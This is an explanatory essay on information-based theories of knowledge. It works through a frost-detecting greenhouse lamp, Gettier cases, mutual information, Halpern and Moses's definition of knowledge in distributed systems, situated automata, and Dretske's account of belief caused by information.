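# Does a system know a fact when its state occurs only if the fact holds and its actions depend on that state?

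## The question and the ideas it needs

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, has mostly focused on what a person needs in order to know something. Some philosophers and computer scientists ask more broadly when a system of any kind, whether a person, an animal or a machine, knows a fact. In one family of answers, knowledge depends on how the system's states correspond to the world. On the simplest version, a system knows a fact when it is in a state that occurs only when the fact holds. Other versions also require that the system's actions depend on its state, or require this instead. Some people defend the strict condition, while others defend versions based on information, on whether a belief would change with the truth, or on action.

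A gardener puts a lamp in a greenhouse and connects it to an outdoor sensor that switches the lamp on when there is frost. Tonight there is frost, and the lamp is on. Does the lamp know that there is frost? Most people would probably say no but have some trouble explaining what is missing. The lamp may need a mind, or at least beliefs, or it may need reasons. Or the problem may be that nothing happens as a result of the lamp being on, or just that the sensor is not good enough.

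### Knowing that something is so

The question is about knowing *that* something is so, such as that there is frost or that the shop is open, rather than knowing a person or a city. This includes knowing *whether* the shop is open, because someone who knows whether it is open knows either that it is or that it is not.

Only truths can be known in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example that nobody could know that eighty-four is a prime number, because it is not one. When a home team wins a seemingly hopeless match in the last seconds, spectators may insist that they "knew" it would lose, but most epistemologists treat that as exaggeration. So if the lamp comes on by mistake one night, it does not know that there is frost that night, whether or not it knows on other nights.

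A lucky guess can be true without being knowledge, so the traditional definition also requires belief and justification. A person knows that p when p is true, the person believes p, and the person has good grounds for believing it. By this definition the lamp doesn't know anything, assuming that lamps have no beliefs. But the philosopher Colin Radford disputed the belief requirement. He described a man who takes a history quiz, thinks he is guessing, and gives the right year for the death of Queen Elizabeth I along with many other right answers. Radford held that the man knows the date because he learned it once and never forgot it, although he does not believe his own answer.

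The better-known problem is that someone can meet all three conditions and still not know. Bertrand Russell's stopped clock, from *Human Knowledge* (1948), comes close to showing this. A man looks at a stopped clock that he thinks is running, and he happens to look at the moment when its hands are right. His belief about the time is true, but he does not know the time. Griffin (2015) points out in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire* that Russell used the clock only against the idea that true belief is knowledge, and so did not give the man any grounds for his belief. We can easily add some by supposing that the clock has just come back from a repairer who swore that it was in perfect order.

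Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, built such cases deliberately. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His conclusion is true and he believes it on good grounds, but he does not know it. The argument assumes that a person can have good grounds for believing something false, and that good grounds for a claim are also good grounds for whatever the person correctly deduces from it.

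In both stories the belief and the fact agree, but nothing keeps them in agreement. The stopped clock would show the same hour whatever the actual time was, and Smith's count of Jones's coins has no connection with the coins in Smith's own pocket. The greenhouse lamp does have a connection to the fact, but it has nothing else that people usually associate with knowing.

### "Only when" and "whenever"

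What kind of connection is needed? Suppose the gardener tests two lamps over 100 nights, 20 of them frosty, and records when each lamp is on.

| | Frost, lamp on | Frost, lamp off | No frost, lamp on | No frost, lamp off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp A | 18 | 2 | 0 | 80 |
| Lamp B | 20 | 0 | 1 | 79 |

Lamp A is on only when there is frost, so it meets the *only-when condition*, which requires that the system be in the state only when the fact holds. Lamp B fails this condition because it came on one night without frost. But B meets the converse, the *detection condition*, which requires that the system be in the state whenever the fact holds. A fails the detection condition because it stayed off on two frosty nights.

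The only-when condition and the detection condition are logically independent, though they are easy to confuse because a perfect instrument meets both. A lamp with no bulb never comes on, so it never comes on without frost and trivially meets the only-when condition. A lamp wired permanently to the mains is always on, so it is on whenever there is frost and trivially meets the detection condition.

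If a device has only two states and is on whenever there is frost, then it is off only when there is no frost. B's being off therefore meets the only-when condition for the absence of frost, and there was no frost on any of the 79 nights it was off. A's being off does not meet the condition, because there was frost on two of the 82 nights it was off. If the only-when condition were the whole definition of knowledge, A would sometimes know that there is frost but never that there is none, while B would sometimes know that there is no frost but never that there is.

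### Four readings of "only when"

So far "only when" has meant that the gardener's record contains no exceptions. This is the weakest reading, and a lamp can satisfy it by accident. A broken lamp might come on only once, when a mouse chews through a wire. If 20 of every 100 nights are frosty, there is a one in five chance that this happens on a frosty night, which would give the lamp a record with no exceptions. Even 18 correct nights could be luck. A lamp that averages one false alarm in every 20 times it comes on has about a 40% chance of coming on 18 times without one (0.95 to the power 18).

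On a stronger reading, a law of nature ensures that the state occurs only if the fact holds. For example, the sensor might contain a strip of two metals that bends as it cools and closes the lamp's circuit at zero degrees. Physics then explains why the lamp has lit only when there was frost. But the laws guarantee this result only if other facts hold too. The wiring has to be sound, and the air has to be damp, because a freezing night can otherwise pass without frost. The laws also don't prevent the gardener's son from lighting the lamp on a warm evening by pressing its test button.

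One could argue that the test button matters only if the boy was at all likely to press it. On this reading, the condition is that the lamp would be on only with frost in *nearby possible situations*, meaning ways things could have gone that differ little from what happened. If the boy had his finger on the button this evening and his mother called him away, a situation in which the lamp comes on without frost was very near, so the lamp fails the condition even though its record still has no errors. If the boy is away at school, that possibility is remote and doesn't count against the lamp. People can disagree about how near is near enough. Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, draws similar distinctions for a principle about inference. He separates a claim that is true because there happen to be no exceptions, a claim about what *would* be so, which allows remote exceptions, and a necessary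 claim, which allows none.

Finally, "only when" can mean that the probability of frost, given that the lamp is on, is 1. Neither this nor "no exceptions" implies the other. The lamp with the mouse has no exceptions on its record, but nobody would call its coming on a sure sign of frost. And if probability means the frequency that a series approaches as it goes on for ever, it can be 1 even if the endless series contains a million exceptions. This reading of "only when" therefore depends on what probability is. Dretske, in *Epistemology and Information*, lists long-run frequency, the physical tendency of a set-up to produce a result, and the degree of confidence that it is rational to have. He prefers an objective reading, on which the probability does not depend on anybody's opinion.

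### How much a lamp tells about frost

Probability also gives a way to grade the lamps. The mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, measures uncertainty in bits. The *entropy* of a question is the average uncertainty about its answer. With several possible answers of probability p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair choice among eight people has 3. Frost on one night in five is less uncertain than a coin toss, because someone who always bets against it will usually win. If one takes the gardener's frequencies as the probabilities, the entropy of frost is

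H = −(0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 × log₂ 0.8) ≈ 0.722 bits

The *mutual information* between lamp and frost is the average amount by which seeing whether the lamp is on reduces this uncertainty. It equals 0.722 minus the average uncertainty that remains, with the on and off cases weighted by how often each occurs.

When lamp A is on, there is certainly frost, so no uncertainty remains. When it is off, the chance of frost is 2 in 82, which leaves 0.1654 bits of uncertainty. The lamp is off on 82% of nights, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.82 × 0.1654 ≈ 0.136 bits.

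Lamp A: 0.722 − 0.136 ≈ 0.586 bits

Lamp B, by contrast, leaves doubt only when it is on, because there is never frost when it is off. When it is on, there is a 1 in 21 chance of a false alarm, which leaves 0.2762 bits of uncertainty. B is on only 21% of the time, so the average uncertainty left is 0.21 × 0.2762 ≈ 0.058 bits.

Lamp B: 0.722 − 0.058 ≈ 0.664 bits

So lamp B, which fails the only-when condition, carries more information about frost than lamp A, which meets it. B would still carry slightly more, at 0.593 bits, if it had given three false alarms, so the difference is not only because B went wrong once and A twice. A's two failures leave a little uncertainty about frost on each of the many nights when it is dark, whereas B's false alarms leave uncertainty only on the few nights when it is on.

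The two standards can give different results because mutual information is an average over everything the device does, while the only-when condition concerns a single state. Dretske gives an example with the same structure. Eight employees choose one of themselves at random for an unpleasant task and send their employer a memo with the name. To protect Barbara, they have agreed to write "Herman" if she is chosen. The choice generates 3 bits of information, and the memos transmit 2.75 bits on average. A memo naming Herman leaves open whether the group chose him or Barbara, but a memo naming Nancy is a perfectly reliable sign that the group chose Nancy.

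Mutual information is different from a state *carrying the information that* something is so. On the strict version, a state carries the information that p when p is certain given the state. Lamp A being on carries the information that there is frost, but lamp B being on does not. On a graded version, the state only has to make p more probable. Both lamps meet this standard, since the chance of frost rises from 20% to about 95% when B is on.

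### Wiring the lamp to a heater

So far the lamp has shone in an empty greenhouse, and nothing has depended on it. What changes if the gardener adds a relay, so that the current that lights the lamp also switches on a heater?

In the tie between lamp and frost, nothing. Lamp A still comes on only with frost, and it still carries 0.586 bits. What has changed is that a part of the world now behaves differently because of the lamp's state: on 18 frosty nights the greenhouse gets heat, and the seedlings live. This is the *use condition*: what the system does depends causally on the state that is tied to the fact. (The "system" has also grown in the process. It is now the lamp and the heater together, and somebody who refuses to credit the lamp with knowledge might look at the larger thing differently.)

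"Causally" matters in that definition because a heater with its own thermostat might come on during exactly the same 18 nights as the lamp, and a record of the two would not show whether the heater depended on the lamp's circuit. Disconnecting the sensor from that circuit on a frosty night would test this. The heater depended on the circuit if it stays off, but not if it comes on anyway. Dependence is also not sufficient by itself. If a loose contact makes the lamp flicker on at random, a heater that runs off the lamp still depends on the lamp's state, but that state is unrelated to frost.

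With the heater, the two kinds of failure also have different consequences. With lamp A, the gardener loses whatever freezes on two nights, and with lamp B, the gardener loses one night's fuel. A gardener with valuable seedlings would choose B, even though only A meets the only-when condition.

A system's state can depend on a fact, and its actions on that state, without the system being aware of either dependence. Epistemologists disagree about whether this matters for knowledge. *Externalism* about knowledge is the view that what turns true belief into knowledge can lie outside the subject's awareness. On this view, a person can know by looking that a wall is blue without having checked that the light is normal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* traces the label to David Armstrong in 1973. *Internalism* about knowledge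 is the view that knowing always also requires something within the subject's own perspective, such as a good reason that the subject could find by reflection.

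## Knowledge as a state that occurs only when the fact holds

In the 1980s, two groups of computer scientists turned the only-when condition into an exact definition of knowledge, for different practical reasons. Designers of computer networks already talked informally about what each computer knows. For example, a computer that sends a packet of data to another keeps a copy until an acknowledgment comes back. The sender then "knows" that the packet has arrived, so it can delete the copy. Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990, revised from a 1984 paper), observed that designers reasoned this way but left knowledge out of their formal proofs, which made the proofs hard to follow.

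The other group worked on robots. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, thought that his field defined machine knowledge too narrowly. Most researchers assumed that a machine knows the sentences it stores and whatever it can deduce from them. He proposed looking instead at how the machine's state relates to the state of its surroundings over time. He called this approach *situated automata*.

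Both groups ended up with the same definition. A machine in a given state knows that p if p holds in every situation in which the machine could be in that state.

### The definition

To make "every situation" exact, let R be the set of all possible *runs*, where a run is one complete possible history of a system and its surroundings. A *point* (r, t) is a time t in a run r. The members of a network, which computer scientists call *processes*, each have a *local state* at every point. The local state of process i, written sᵢ(r, t), is everything about its own condition at that moment. Then

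process i knows p at (r, t) if and only if p holds at every point (r′, t′) in R where sᵢ(r′, t′) = sᵢ(r, t).

Halpern and Moses write Kᵢp for "process i knows p". They allow a process's knowledge to be defined by something other than its local state, as long as that depends only on what has happened to the process so far.

The robotics version starts from a part of a machine, such as a wire or a memory register. If part a has the value v, we can collect all the points at which it has that value:

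Mₐ(v) = {(r, t) : a has the value v at time t in run r}

In *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990) say that a part *a* of a system, when in a given state, has the information that *p* if *p* holds at every point where *a* is in that state. If the part is a whole process, this definition coincides with Halpern and Moses's. Halpern and Moses credit the idea to Rosenschein and Cynthia Dwork, who suggested it to them independently.

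The gardener's record of 100 nights described what actually happened, but R also includes runs that never happen. The lit lamp knows that there is frost if and only if R contains no run in which the lamp lights without frost. If the boy presses the test button on a warm evening in even one run, the lit lamp never knows that there is frost, even on nights when there is. So the definition can't be applied until someone chooses R. Halpern and Moses derive R from the programs that the processes follow and from assumptions about the network. For example, if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, R contains runs with arbitrarily long delays.

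The definition doesn't require that anything use the state, so the lamp in the empty greenhouse qualifies just as the lamp with the heater does. It also doesn't require the state to occur every time the fact holds, so a lamp that misses most frosts can still count as knowing about the ones for which it lights.

### Two sensors and one bit of memory

Suppose frost forms exactly when the air is both freezing and damp. The gardener builds a machine with one sensor that reads 1 exactly when the air is freezing and another that reads 1 exactly when it is damp. It also has one bit of memory, which starts each evening at 0 and changes to 1 after any reading in which both sensors read 1. The machine takes only two readings a night, at dusk and at midnight.

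There are four kinds of weather at each reading, so there are 16 possible nights and 32 points. The machine has eight possible states.

| Freezing | Damp | Memory | Points with this state | What the state carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | Frost is forming, for the first time tonight |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | It is freezing and dry, and there has been no frost tonight |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | It is mild and damp, and there has been no frost tonight |
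| 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | It is mild and dry, and there has been no frost tonight |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | It is midnight, and frost is forming as it did at dusk |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | It is midnight, freezing and dry, and frost formed at dusk |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | It is midnight, mild and damp, and frost formed at dusk |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | It is midnight, mild and dry, and frost formed at dusk |

The freezing sensor reads 1 at 16 points, but frost is forming at only 8 of them, because the air is dry at the others. So this sensor does not carry the information that frost is forming. The damp sensor doesn't either, because it also reads 1 at points where it isn't freezing. But both sensors read 1 at exactly 8 points, and frost is forming at all 8, so the pair carries that information. The memory is 0 at 7 of these points, and at each of those 7 this is the first frost of the night, which is a fact that only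 the two sensors and the memory together carry.

In general, a pair of parts has its joint value only at points where each part has its own value:

M₍ₐ,ᵦ₎(u, v) = Mₐ(u) ∩ Mᵦ(v)

Adding a part can remove points from the set but never add any, so the larger machine carries all the information that its parts carry. An engineer can therefore design the parts separately and rely on what each one carries after putting them together. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, apply the idea even to single logic gates and treat the components of a circuit as agents among whom information flows. Halpern and Moses use the same notion for groups of processes. A group has *distributed knowledge* of a fact if a single agent with all the members' states would know it. The two sensors have distributed knowledge of frost in this sense.

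The table also shows that the machine sometimes knows the time without a clock, which the gardener may not have planned. Its memory is never 1 at dusk, so whenever the memory is 1, the machine knows that it is midnight.

### What follows from the definition

Knowledge defined this way obeys a set of laws that logicians call S5. They hold because having the same local state is an equivalence relation between points. Every point has the same state as itself. If one point has the same state as a second, the second has the same state as the first. If two points each have the same state as a third, they have the same state as each other.

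Kᵢp → p

A machine knows only truths. If it knows p at some point, then p holds at every point where the machine is in the same state, including that one.

(Kᵢp and Kᵢ(p → q)) → Kᵢq

A machine that knows p, and knows that p implies q, also knows q. Both p and "p implies q" hold at every point where the machine is in its present state, so q holds at all those points too, which is what it takes to know q. Whatever state it is in, a machine also knows everything that holds at all the points in R. For example, the greenhouse machine always knows that frost requires damp air.

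Kᵢp → KᵢKᵢp

A machine that knows p also knows that it knows p. If it knows p at the present point, then p holds at every point where it is in the same state. The machine therefore knows p at each of those points, since they all share that state. So "the machine knows p" holds at all of them, which means that the machine knows that it knows p.

not-Kᵢp → Kᵢ(not-Kᵢp)

A machine that does not know p knows that it does not. If it does not know p, then p is false at some point x where the machine is in its present state. Because of x, the machine does not know p at any point where it is in that state. It is therefore in that state only when it does not know p, which means it knows that it does not know p.

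The greenhouse machine illustrates this last law. When both sensors read 1 and the memory is 0, the machine could be at any of four points at dusk or three at midnight, so it does not know the hour. This is true at all seven points, so by the definition the machine knows that it does not know the hour.

Whether a machine knows p depends only on its state, so a machine that does not know p is in a state that occurs only when it does not know p. By the definition, it therefore knows that it does not know p. This law can hold even for a few logic gates, because it does not require them to be aware of their ignorance. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, acknowledge that philosophers have rejected S5 as an account of human knowledge, because people do not know everything that follows from what they know and can be unaware of what they do not know. They reply that the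 laws are not controversial for knowledge in this information-based sense. That is correct, since the laws follow from the definition, but it leaves open whether the definition captures what people ordinarily mean by "know".

### How much of the past counts

At midnight, if the memory is 0 and the air is mild, the machine does not know whether it was freezing at dusk. It knew at dusk, but it kept only one bit, and that bit has the same value after a cold, dry dusk as after a warm one. If we judged the machine by its whole history instead of its present state, it would still count as knowing.

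In *What Processes Know*, Katz and Taubenfeld use a small program to show how much this choice matters. One process picks 1 or 2 and sends the number to a second process. The second picks 1, 2 or 3, adds the number it received, and returns the sum. The first process then replaces its own number with the sum. Suppose the first process started with 1 and now holds 3. What does it know about the number the second process picked?

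| What counts as the first process's information | What it knows about the other number |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the text of the program | It is 1, 2 or 3, or not yet chosen |
| Its position in the program | It is 1, 2 or 3 |
| Its present state, which includes the 3 | It is 1 or 2 |
| Its complete history, which includes the 1 it picked | It is 2 |

Halpern and Moses do not think there is a single right choice among these. They use complete histories to prove that a task is impossible, because a process that cannot do it using its whole history cannot do it using less. A real machine is usually closer to the third row, since a machine that never forgets generally needs unlimited memory.

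### Gaining knowledge from a message

A process can come to know a fact by receiving a message. Suppose A sends a packet to B over a line that sometimes loses messages. A is in the same state whether the packet arrives or the line loses it, so A does not yet know that B has the packet. When B receives it, B enters a state that occurs only if A sent the packet, so B knows that A sent it. B's program sends an acknowledgment only after receiving the packet. If the acknowledgment reaches A, A enters a state that occurs only if B received the packet, so A knows that B has it. But B does not know that A knows, because B would be in the same state if the line had lost the acknowledgment.

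Chandy and Misra prove in *How Processes Learn* (1985) that a process in such a system can learn about other processes by receiving a message but not by sending one. They describe a system without clocks, by the order in which its processes send messages, receive messages and do internal work, and they let each process keep its complete history. When a process receives a message, it can rule out every history of the system in which nobody had sent that message, so the set of histories compatible with its own can shrink. Sending a message rules nothing out, because the process decides to send only on the basis of what has already happened to it.

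The theorem concerns facts that other processes control, such as whether a distant computer has finished a calculation. A process can gain knowledge of such a fact only by receiving a message, and can lose it only by sending one. Knowledge about another process's knowledge requires a chain of messages. If B does not know a fact, and later C knows that B knows it, then messages must have passed from B to C in the meantime, perhaps through other processes.

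Losing knowledge also requires communication. Chandy and Misra imagine five processes in a row that pass a single token back and forth between neighbors, starting from the left end. When the middle process has the token, it knows that its left neighbor knows that the leftmost process does not have it. The middle process keeps this knowledge until it hands the token to its left neighbor, which could then pass it to the leftmost process.

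These results can show that a task is impossible. When a process crashes, it stops sending messages, but the other processes could have received the same messages if it were healthy and just slow. So they can never know that it has crashed. Engineers get around this with time-outs, which work only if there is a limit on how slow a healthy process or a message can be.

A message can also give the receiver knowledge that the sender lacks. In an example from Fagin and colleagues, Alice sends Bob the message "Hello" over a line that may be down. If it arrives, Bob knows that the line is up, but Alice does not. Bob learns this from the message's arrival, regardless of what its words mean.

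Halpern and Moses apply the same reasoning to two generals who can win only by attacking at the same time, and who communicate through a messenger the enemy might capture. Each delivery adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows that A knows". To attack together without risk, the generals would need every level, which Halpern and Moses call *common knowledge*. They prove that no number of deliveries can produce it, so generals who insist on certainty never attack.

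### Circuits without sentences

Rosenschein and Kaelbling argue that it is useful to say a circuit knows something, even if it contains no sentence that expresses what it knows, because engineers can prove things about such a circuit and can also make it fast.

The greenhouse machine's memory follows a single rule:

new memory = old memory OR (freezing AND damp)

The device needs only two logic gates and one bit of memory. No part of it encodes the sentence "frost has already formed tonight", yet we can prove that its memory is 1 exactly when that sentence is true. At dusk the memory is 0 and no frost has formed, so the memory starts out correct. Suppose it is correct at one reading. If it then becomes or stays 1, frost had already formed or was forming at that reading, so frost has formed by the next reading. If it stays 0, neither was the case, so no frost has formed by the next reading.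 The memory is therefore correct at every reading, however many there are in a night.

In their 1990 report, Rosenschein and Kaelbling give a general method for building such machines. One starts with the facts that the current input and memory carry, works out what must be true one step later, and picks the memory value that represents as much of this as possible. They prove by the same two-stage argument that the memory stays accurate, provided that the inputs are accurate and the designer's description of the world is correct.

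In a language called Ruler, the designer writes rules about the environment and names the conditions that the machine should track. A compiler then searches for proofs and turns them into a circuit. In one example from the report, a memory location holds a lower limit for the age of a man called Fred. If one source implies that he is at least 14 and another that he is at least 20, the circuit keeps 20. From the rule that people can vote at 18, the compiler can also derive a comparison. If the stored limit is 18 or more, the machine has the information that Fred can vote. If it is lower, the machine has no information either way, because Fred may be older than the limit. All the logical deduction happens before the machine is switched on, so each update takes the same short time, no matter how hard it would have been to deduce the fact from a set of sentences.

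In the worst case, the number of gates needed for this speed grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and the report acknowledges that a guarantee of constant time is then "merely academic". Kaelbling (1993), in *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents*, claims that symbolic representations are inefficient and hard to keep correct in many cases but preferable in others. The theory also has a probabilistic version for machines whose states make a fact likely without guaranteeing it.

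### Knowledge as stored sentences

Rosenschein opposed the standard view in artificial intelligence. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes held that a program that can act intelligently needs a general representation of the world, which it uses to interpret its inputs. This representation is usually a store of sentences in a formal language whose meaning the designer has fixed. The designer supplies some of the sentences, perception adds others, and rules of inference produce more. On this view, the machine knows that there is frost if it has stored the sentence "there is frost" or can derive it from "it is freezing", "it is damp" and "freezing, damp air brings frost".

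Rosenschein and Kaelbling recognize that this view lets the designer see what each sentence means, use the methods of logic, and give the machine far more beliefs than anybody could write down one by one. A defender could add that a machine with stored sentences can use its knowledge for new purposes. If it is given the new sentence "frost kills tomatoes", it can conclude that the tomatoes are in danger. The greenhouse circuit can't use that sentence unless somebody redesigns the circuit.

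On the other hand, a machine with a faulty sensor can store "there is frost" on a warm night, so this view has to add truth as a separate requirement. Even that is not enough, since the sentence might be true by luck, like the belief of the man who looked at the stopped clock. The strict definition excludes both cases as long as R includes the runs in which such failures occur. But it also implies that machines can know facts they have no means of expressing or using.

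Network researchers openly accepted that drawback because they were not trying to describe what goes on inside a process. Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge "external". The designer uses it to reason about the system, and a process cannot answer questions on the basis of what it knows in this sense. Katz and Taubenfeld ask what it means for "(an observer of) a process" to know something. Halpern and Moses say that there is no single correct account of what a process knows, and that for some purposes it makes sense to count only the facts that appear explicitly in its database. They point out that their own definition ascribes knowledge to a process that is not aware of it and has computed nothing. Under that definition, even a process that is always in the same state knows every fact that holds throughout R. They think the definition should often take a process's computing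 power into account when knowledge is supposed to match what the process can do.

Rosenschein was more ambitious and presented his approach as an alternative account of what it means for a machine to know a proposition. A network designer doesn't need such an account. If A is in a certain state only when the packet has arrived, a program that deletes the copy only in that state is safe in every run in R, even if A has no more knowledge than the greenhouse lamp.

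## Knowledge as belief caused by information

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske wanted an account of knowledge that would fit people and animals. He kept the idea of a state that occurs only when a fact holds, but in his theory that state is a signal, such as a gauge reading or the light that reaches an eye. The receiver of the signal knows the fact only if the information in the signal causes the receiver to believe it.

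In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) limits the theory to what someone can know about an object by perceiving it, for example that it is blue, or moving, or a dog. A person who looks at a half-full bottle in good light knows that there is wine left, and Dretske does not think she also needs evidence or reasons. He also wants to allow that frogs and rats might know things, although they can't justify their beliefs.

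### The two definitions

A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1

Here, s is what the information is about, F is a property, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The first half is the strict version of carrying information, now relative to k. The second half excludes facts that were already certain given k.

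The definition of knowledge, as Jaeger (2004) states it, builds on this one. A subject knows that s is F if and only if the subject believes that s is F and the information that s is F causes or causally sustains this belief. "Sustains" covers people who already had the belief before they received the information. Suppose the gardener believes that there is frost tonight because of an old almanac, and then she sees lamp A shining. She knows that there is frost if the lamp now sustains her belief.

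Dretske uses a shell game to show how k affects the information a signal carries. A peanut is under one of four shells. Anna has already seen that shells 1 and 2 are empty. Ben has just arrived and knows only that the peanut is under one of the four. Then both see that shell 3 is empty. The probability that the peanut is under shell 4 rises from 1/2 to 1 for Anna, but only from 1/4 to 1/3 for Ben. So for Anna, the empty shell carries the information that the peanut is under shell 4, while for Ben it carries only the information that the peanut is not under shell 3.

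Dretske's account looks circular because it defines knowledge by information, and information partly by what the receiver already knows. He replied that if one traces this earlier knowledge back, one eventually reaches information that does not depend on any prior knowledge about the source. For example, Anna knows that shell 2 is empty because she saw it, and what she saw carried that information whatever she knew about shell 1. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, finds no detailed version of this reply in the literature. Even the shell game raises a difficulty for it, since Anna also has to know that there is a peanut under one of the shells. If somebody told her so, a defender of the reply has to explain how that person's words made it certain.

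The theory explains why Smith, in Gettier's story, did not know the truth he deduced from the false claim that Jones would get the job. A person can have good reasons to believe something false, but a signal can carry the information that something is so only if it is true. The president's assurance therefore did not carry the information that Jones would get the job, and Smith's belief was not caused by information. The stopped clock also carried no information about the time.

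### What belief and causation add

The definition from situated automata requires that the knower's own state occur only when the fact holds. Dretske requires this only of the signal, so the belief itself can also occur when the fact doesn't hold. He imagines a gullible man who will believe almost anything he hears, including that there are three elephants in your backyard. The man's belief doesn't show that the elephants are there. But if he looks out of the window and sees three elephants, what he sees carries the information and causes his belief, so he knows that they are there, even though a joker could have given him the same belief.

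While he is looking, the man also knows by the earlier definition, because his local state includes what he sees. Suppose that next week he still believes there were elephants but has lost every trace of how he found out. A joker's story could have left him in exactly the same state, so by the earlier definition he no longer knows. If we extend Dretske's definition from perception to memory, he still knows, because information caused his belief.

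The greenhouse lamp fails Dretske's definition for a different reason. Its light carries information about frost, but the lamp has no belief for the information to cause. This conclusion depends on how beliefs differ from other states that carry information.

### From averages to single signals

Dretske took his measures of information from Shannon's theory, but Shannon's averages can't tell us what a particular message is about. If one letter reports a grandmother's stroke and another a daughter's engagement, we can average how much information they carry, but there is no average of the two pieces of news. So Dretske measured single events and single signals. The amount of information that a fact generates is greater the less likely the fact was:

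−log₂ P(s is F)

He calculated how much of this a signal r carries by subtracting E(r), the uncertainty about the source that remains after r arrives. Communication engineers call E(r) *equivocation*.

Frost has a probability of 0.2 on any night, so it generates 2.32 bits when it occurs. When lamp A is on, no uncertainty remains, and its light carries all 2.32 bits. When lamp B is on, 0.28 bits of uncertainty remain, so its light carries about 2.05 bits. Dretske's standard requires all 2.32, so someone who relies on lamp B never knows that there is frost.

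Scarantino points out an error in this measure. E(r) is still an average over all the conditions that might exist at the source, so the formula does not isolate the connection between one signal and one fact. We can see the problem on the night when lamp B came on without frost. The absence of frost generates 0.32 bits, and subtracting the equivocation of 0.28 leaves about 0.05 bits. By this formula, the lit lamp carries a small positive amount of information about the absence of frost, although it makes the absence of frost much *less* likely. A measure that Robert Fano published in 1961 avoids this:

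log₂ [P(s is F | r) / P(s is F)]

For lamp B's light, this gives 2.25 bits about frost and −4.07 bits about its absence. The error does not affect Dretske's definition of content, because when the probability is 1, no equivocation remains and the two measures agree.

One might still object to judging by single signals. Dretske's later paper *Epistemology and Information* describes a meter that measures some quantity Q. It is perfectly reliable below 100 and erratic above 100, but its users don't know this. The meter reads 84, and it would not read 84 unless Q were 84, so the reading meets the 1981 definition. But someone who trusts it would have trusted a reading of 104 just as readily. Anyone who denies that this person knows Q is 84 is judging the signal by the reliability of the whole channel, which is what Shannon's averages measure. Dretske judged by the single signal in 1981, but in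 the later paper he treats the choice between the two standards as one that communication theory cannot settle.

### How a belief differs from a signal

A signal always carries more than one piece of information. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries that information too. Dretske calls this rule the *xerox principle*, because a perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. He says the information about the button is *nested* in the information about the bell. Likewise, whatever carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen, since nothing can be water without oxygen.

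Beliefs are more selective. Someone who has never heard of oxygen can believe that there is water in a glass. To explain this, Dretske distinguishes two ways of coding information. A structure carries a piece of information in *digital* form if this is the most specific information it carries about the object, and in *analog* form if it also carries more specific information. A photograph of an apple carries the information that it is an apple in analog form, because it also shows the apple's size, color and position next to an orange. The statement "That is an apple" leaves out these details, so it carries the information in digital form.

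According to Dretske, sensory experience is analog and belief is digital. If you glance around a well-lit room with 28 people in plain view, you see all of them, so your experience carries the information that there are 28. But if you didn't count them, you have no belief about the number. To form a belief, you have to extract one piece of information and discard the rest. Dretske compares this to a computer program that recognizes letters. The program has to ignore the size, color and orientation of each A to recognize them all as the same letter.

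Digital coding alone doesn't explain why the belief is about water rather than oxygen, because the information about oxygen is nested in the information about water. Dretske therefore appeals to learning. A child learning the concept of water sees many samples and is corrected until some structure in her brain responds to water consistently. Every sample she learned to accept contained oxygen, but she does not respond to rust or air, which also contain oxygen, so she has not become sensitive to oxygen. Her belief is about what training has made her sensitive to, and it can be false if something else later triggers the same structure.

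This may not exclude the greenhouse lamp, because a thermostat that switches a lamp on at zero degrees also discards information. The light looks the same at minus one and at minus ten. Dretske accepts that thermometers and voltmeters have contents of a primitive kind, but says that people differ from them in how they process, encode and use information. Learning is one difference, but he leaves room for creatures that are born with concepts, so it can't be the only one. Another is that beliefs combine with desires and fears to guide behavior. The use condition is therefore part of what makes a state a belief in his theory, and he later developed it into a theory of behavior.

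### How information can cause a belief

It sounds odd to say that information causes anything. When light from the lamp reaches the gardener's eye and her nerves respond, these physical events seem to leave nothing for the information to cause.

Dretske uses a knock at the door to explain what it means for information to cause a belief. You and a friend have agreed on a signal of three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. This pattern carries the information that your friend has arrived, while the pitch and loudness of the knocks do not. The information causes your belief if the properties that carry it produce the belief. So if the pattern convinces you that your friend has arrived, your belief is knowledge.

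But suppose you are so eager for company that any knock would have convinced you that your friend had arrived. Your friend gives the agreed signal, and you form a true belief. The signal carries the right information and causes your belief, but you don't know that your friend has arrived, at least if somebody else could have been knocking, because the pattern of the knocks made no difference to what you believed. The same knocks might frighten a fly or rattle the windows, but any knocks that loud would have done so, so the information didn't cause those effects either.

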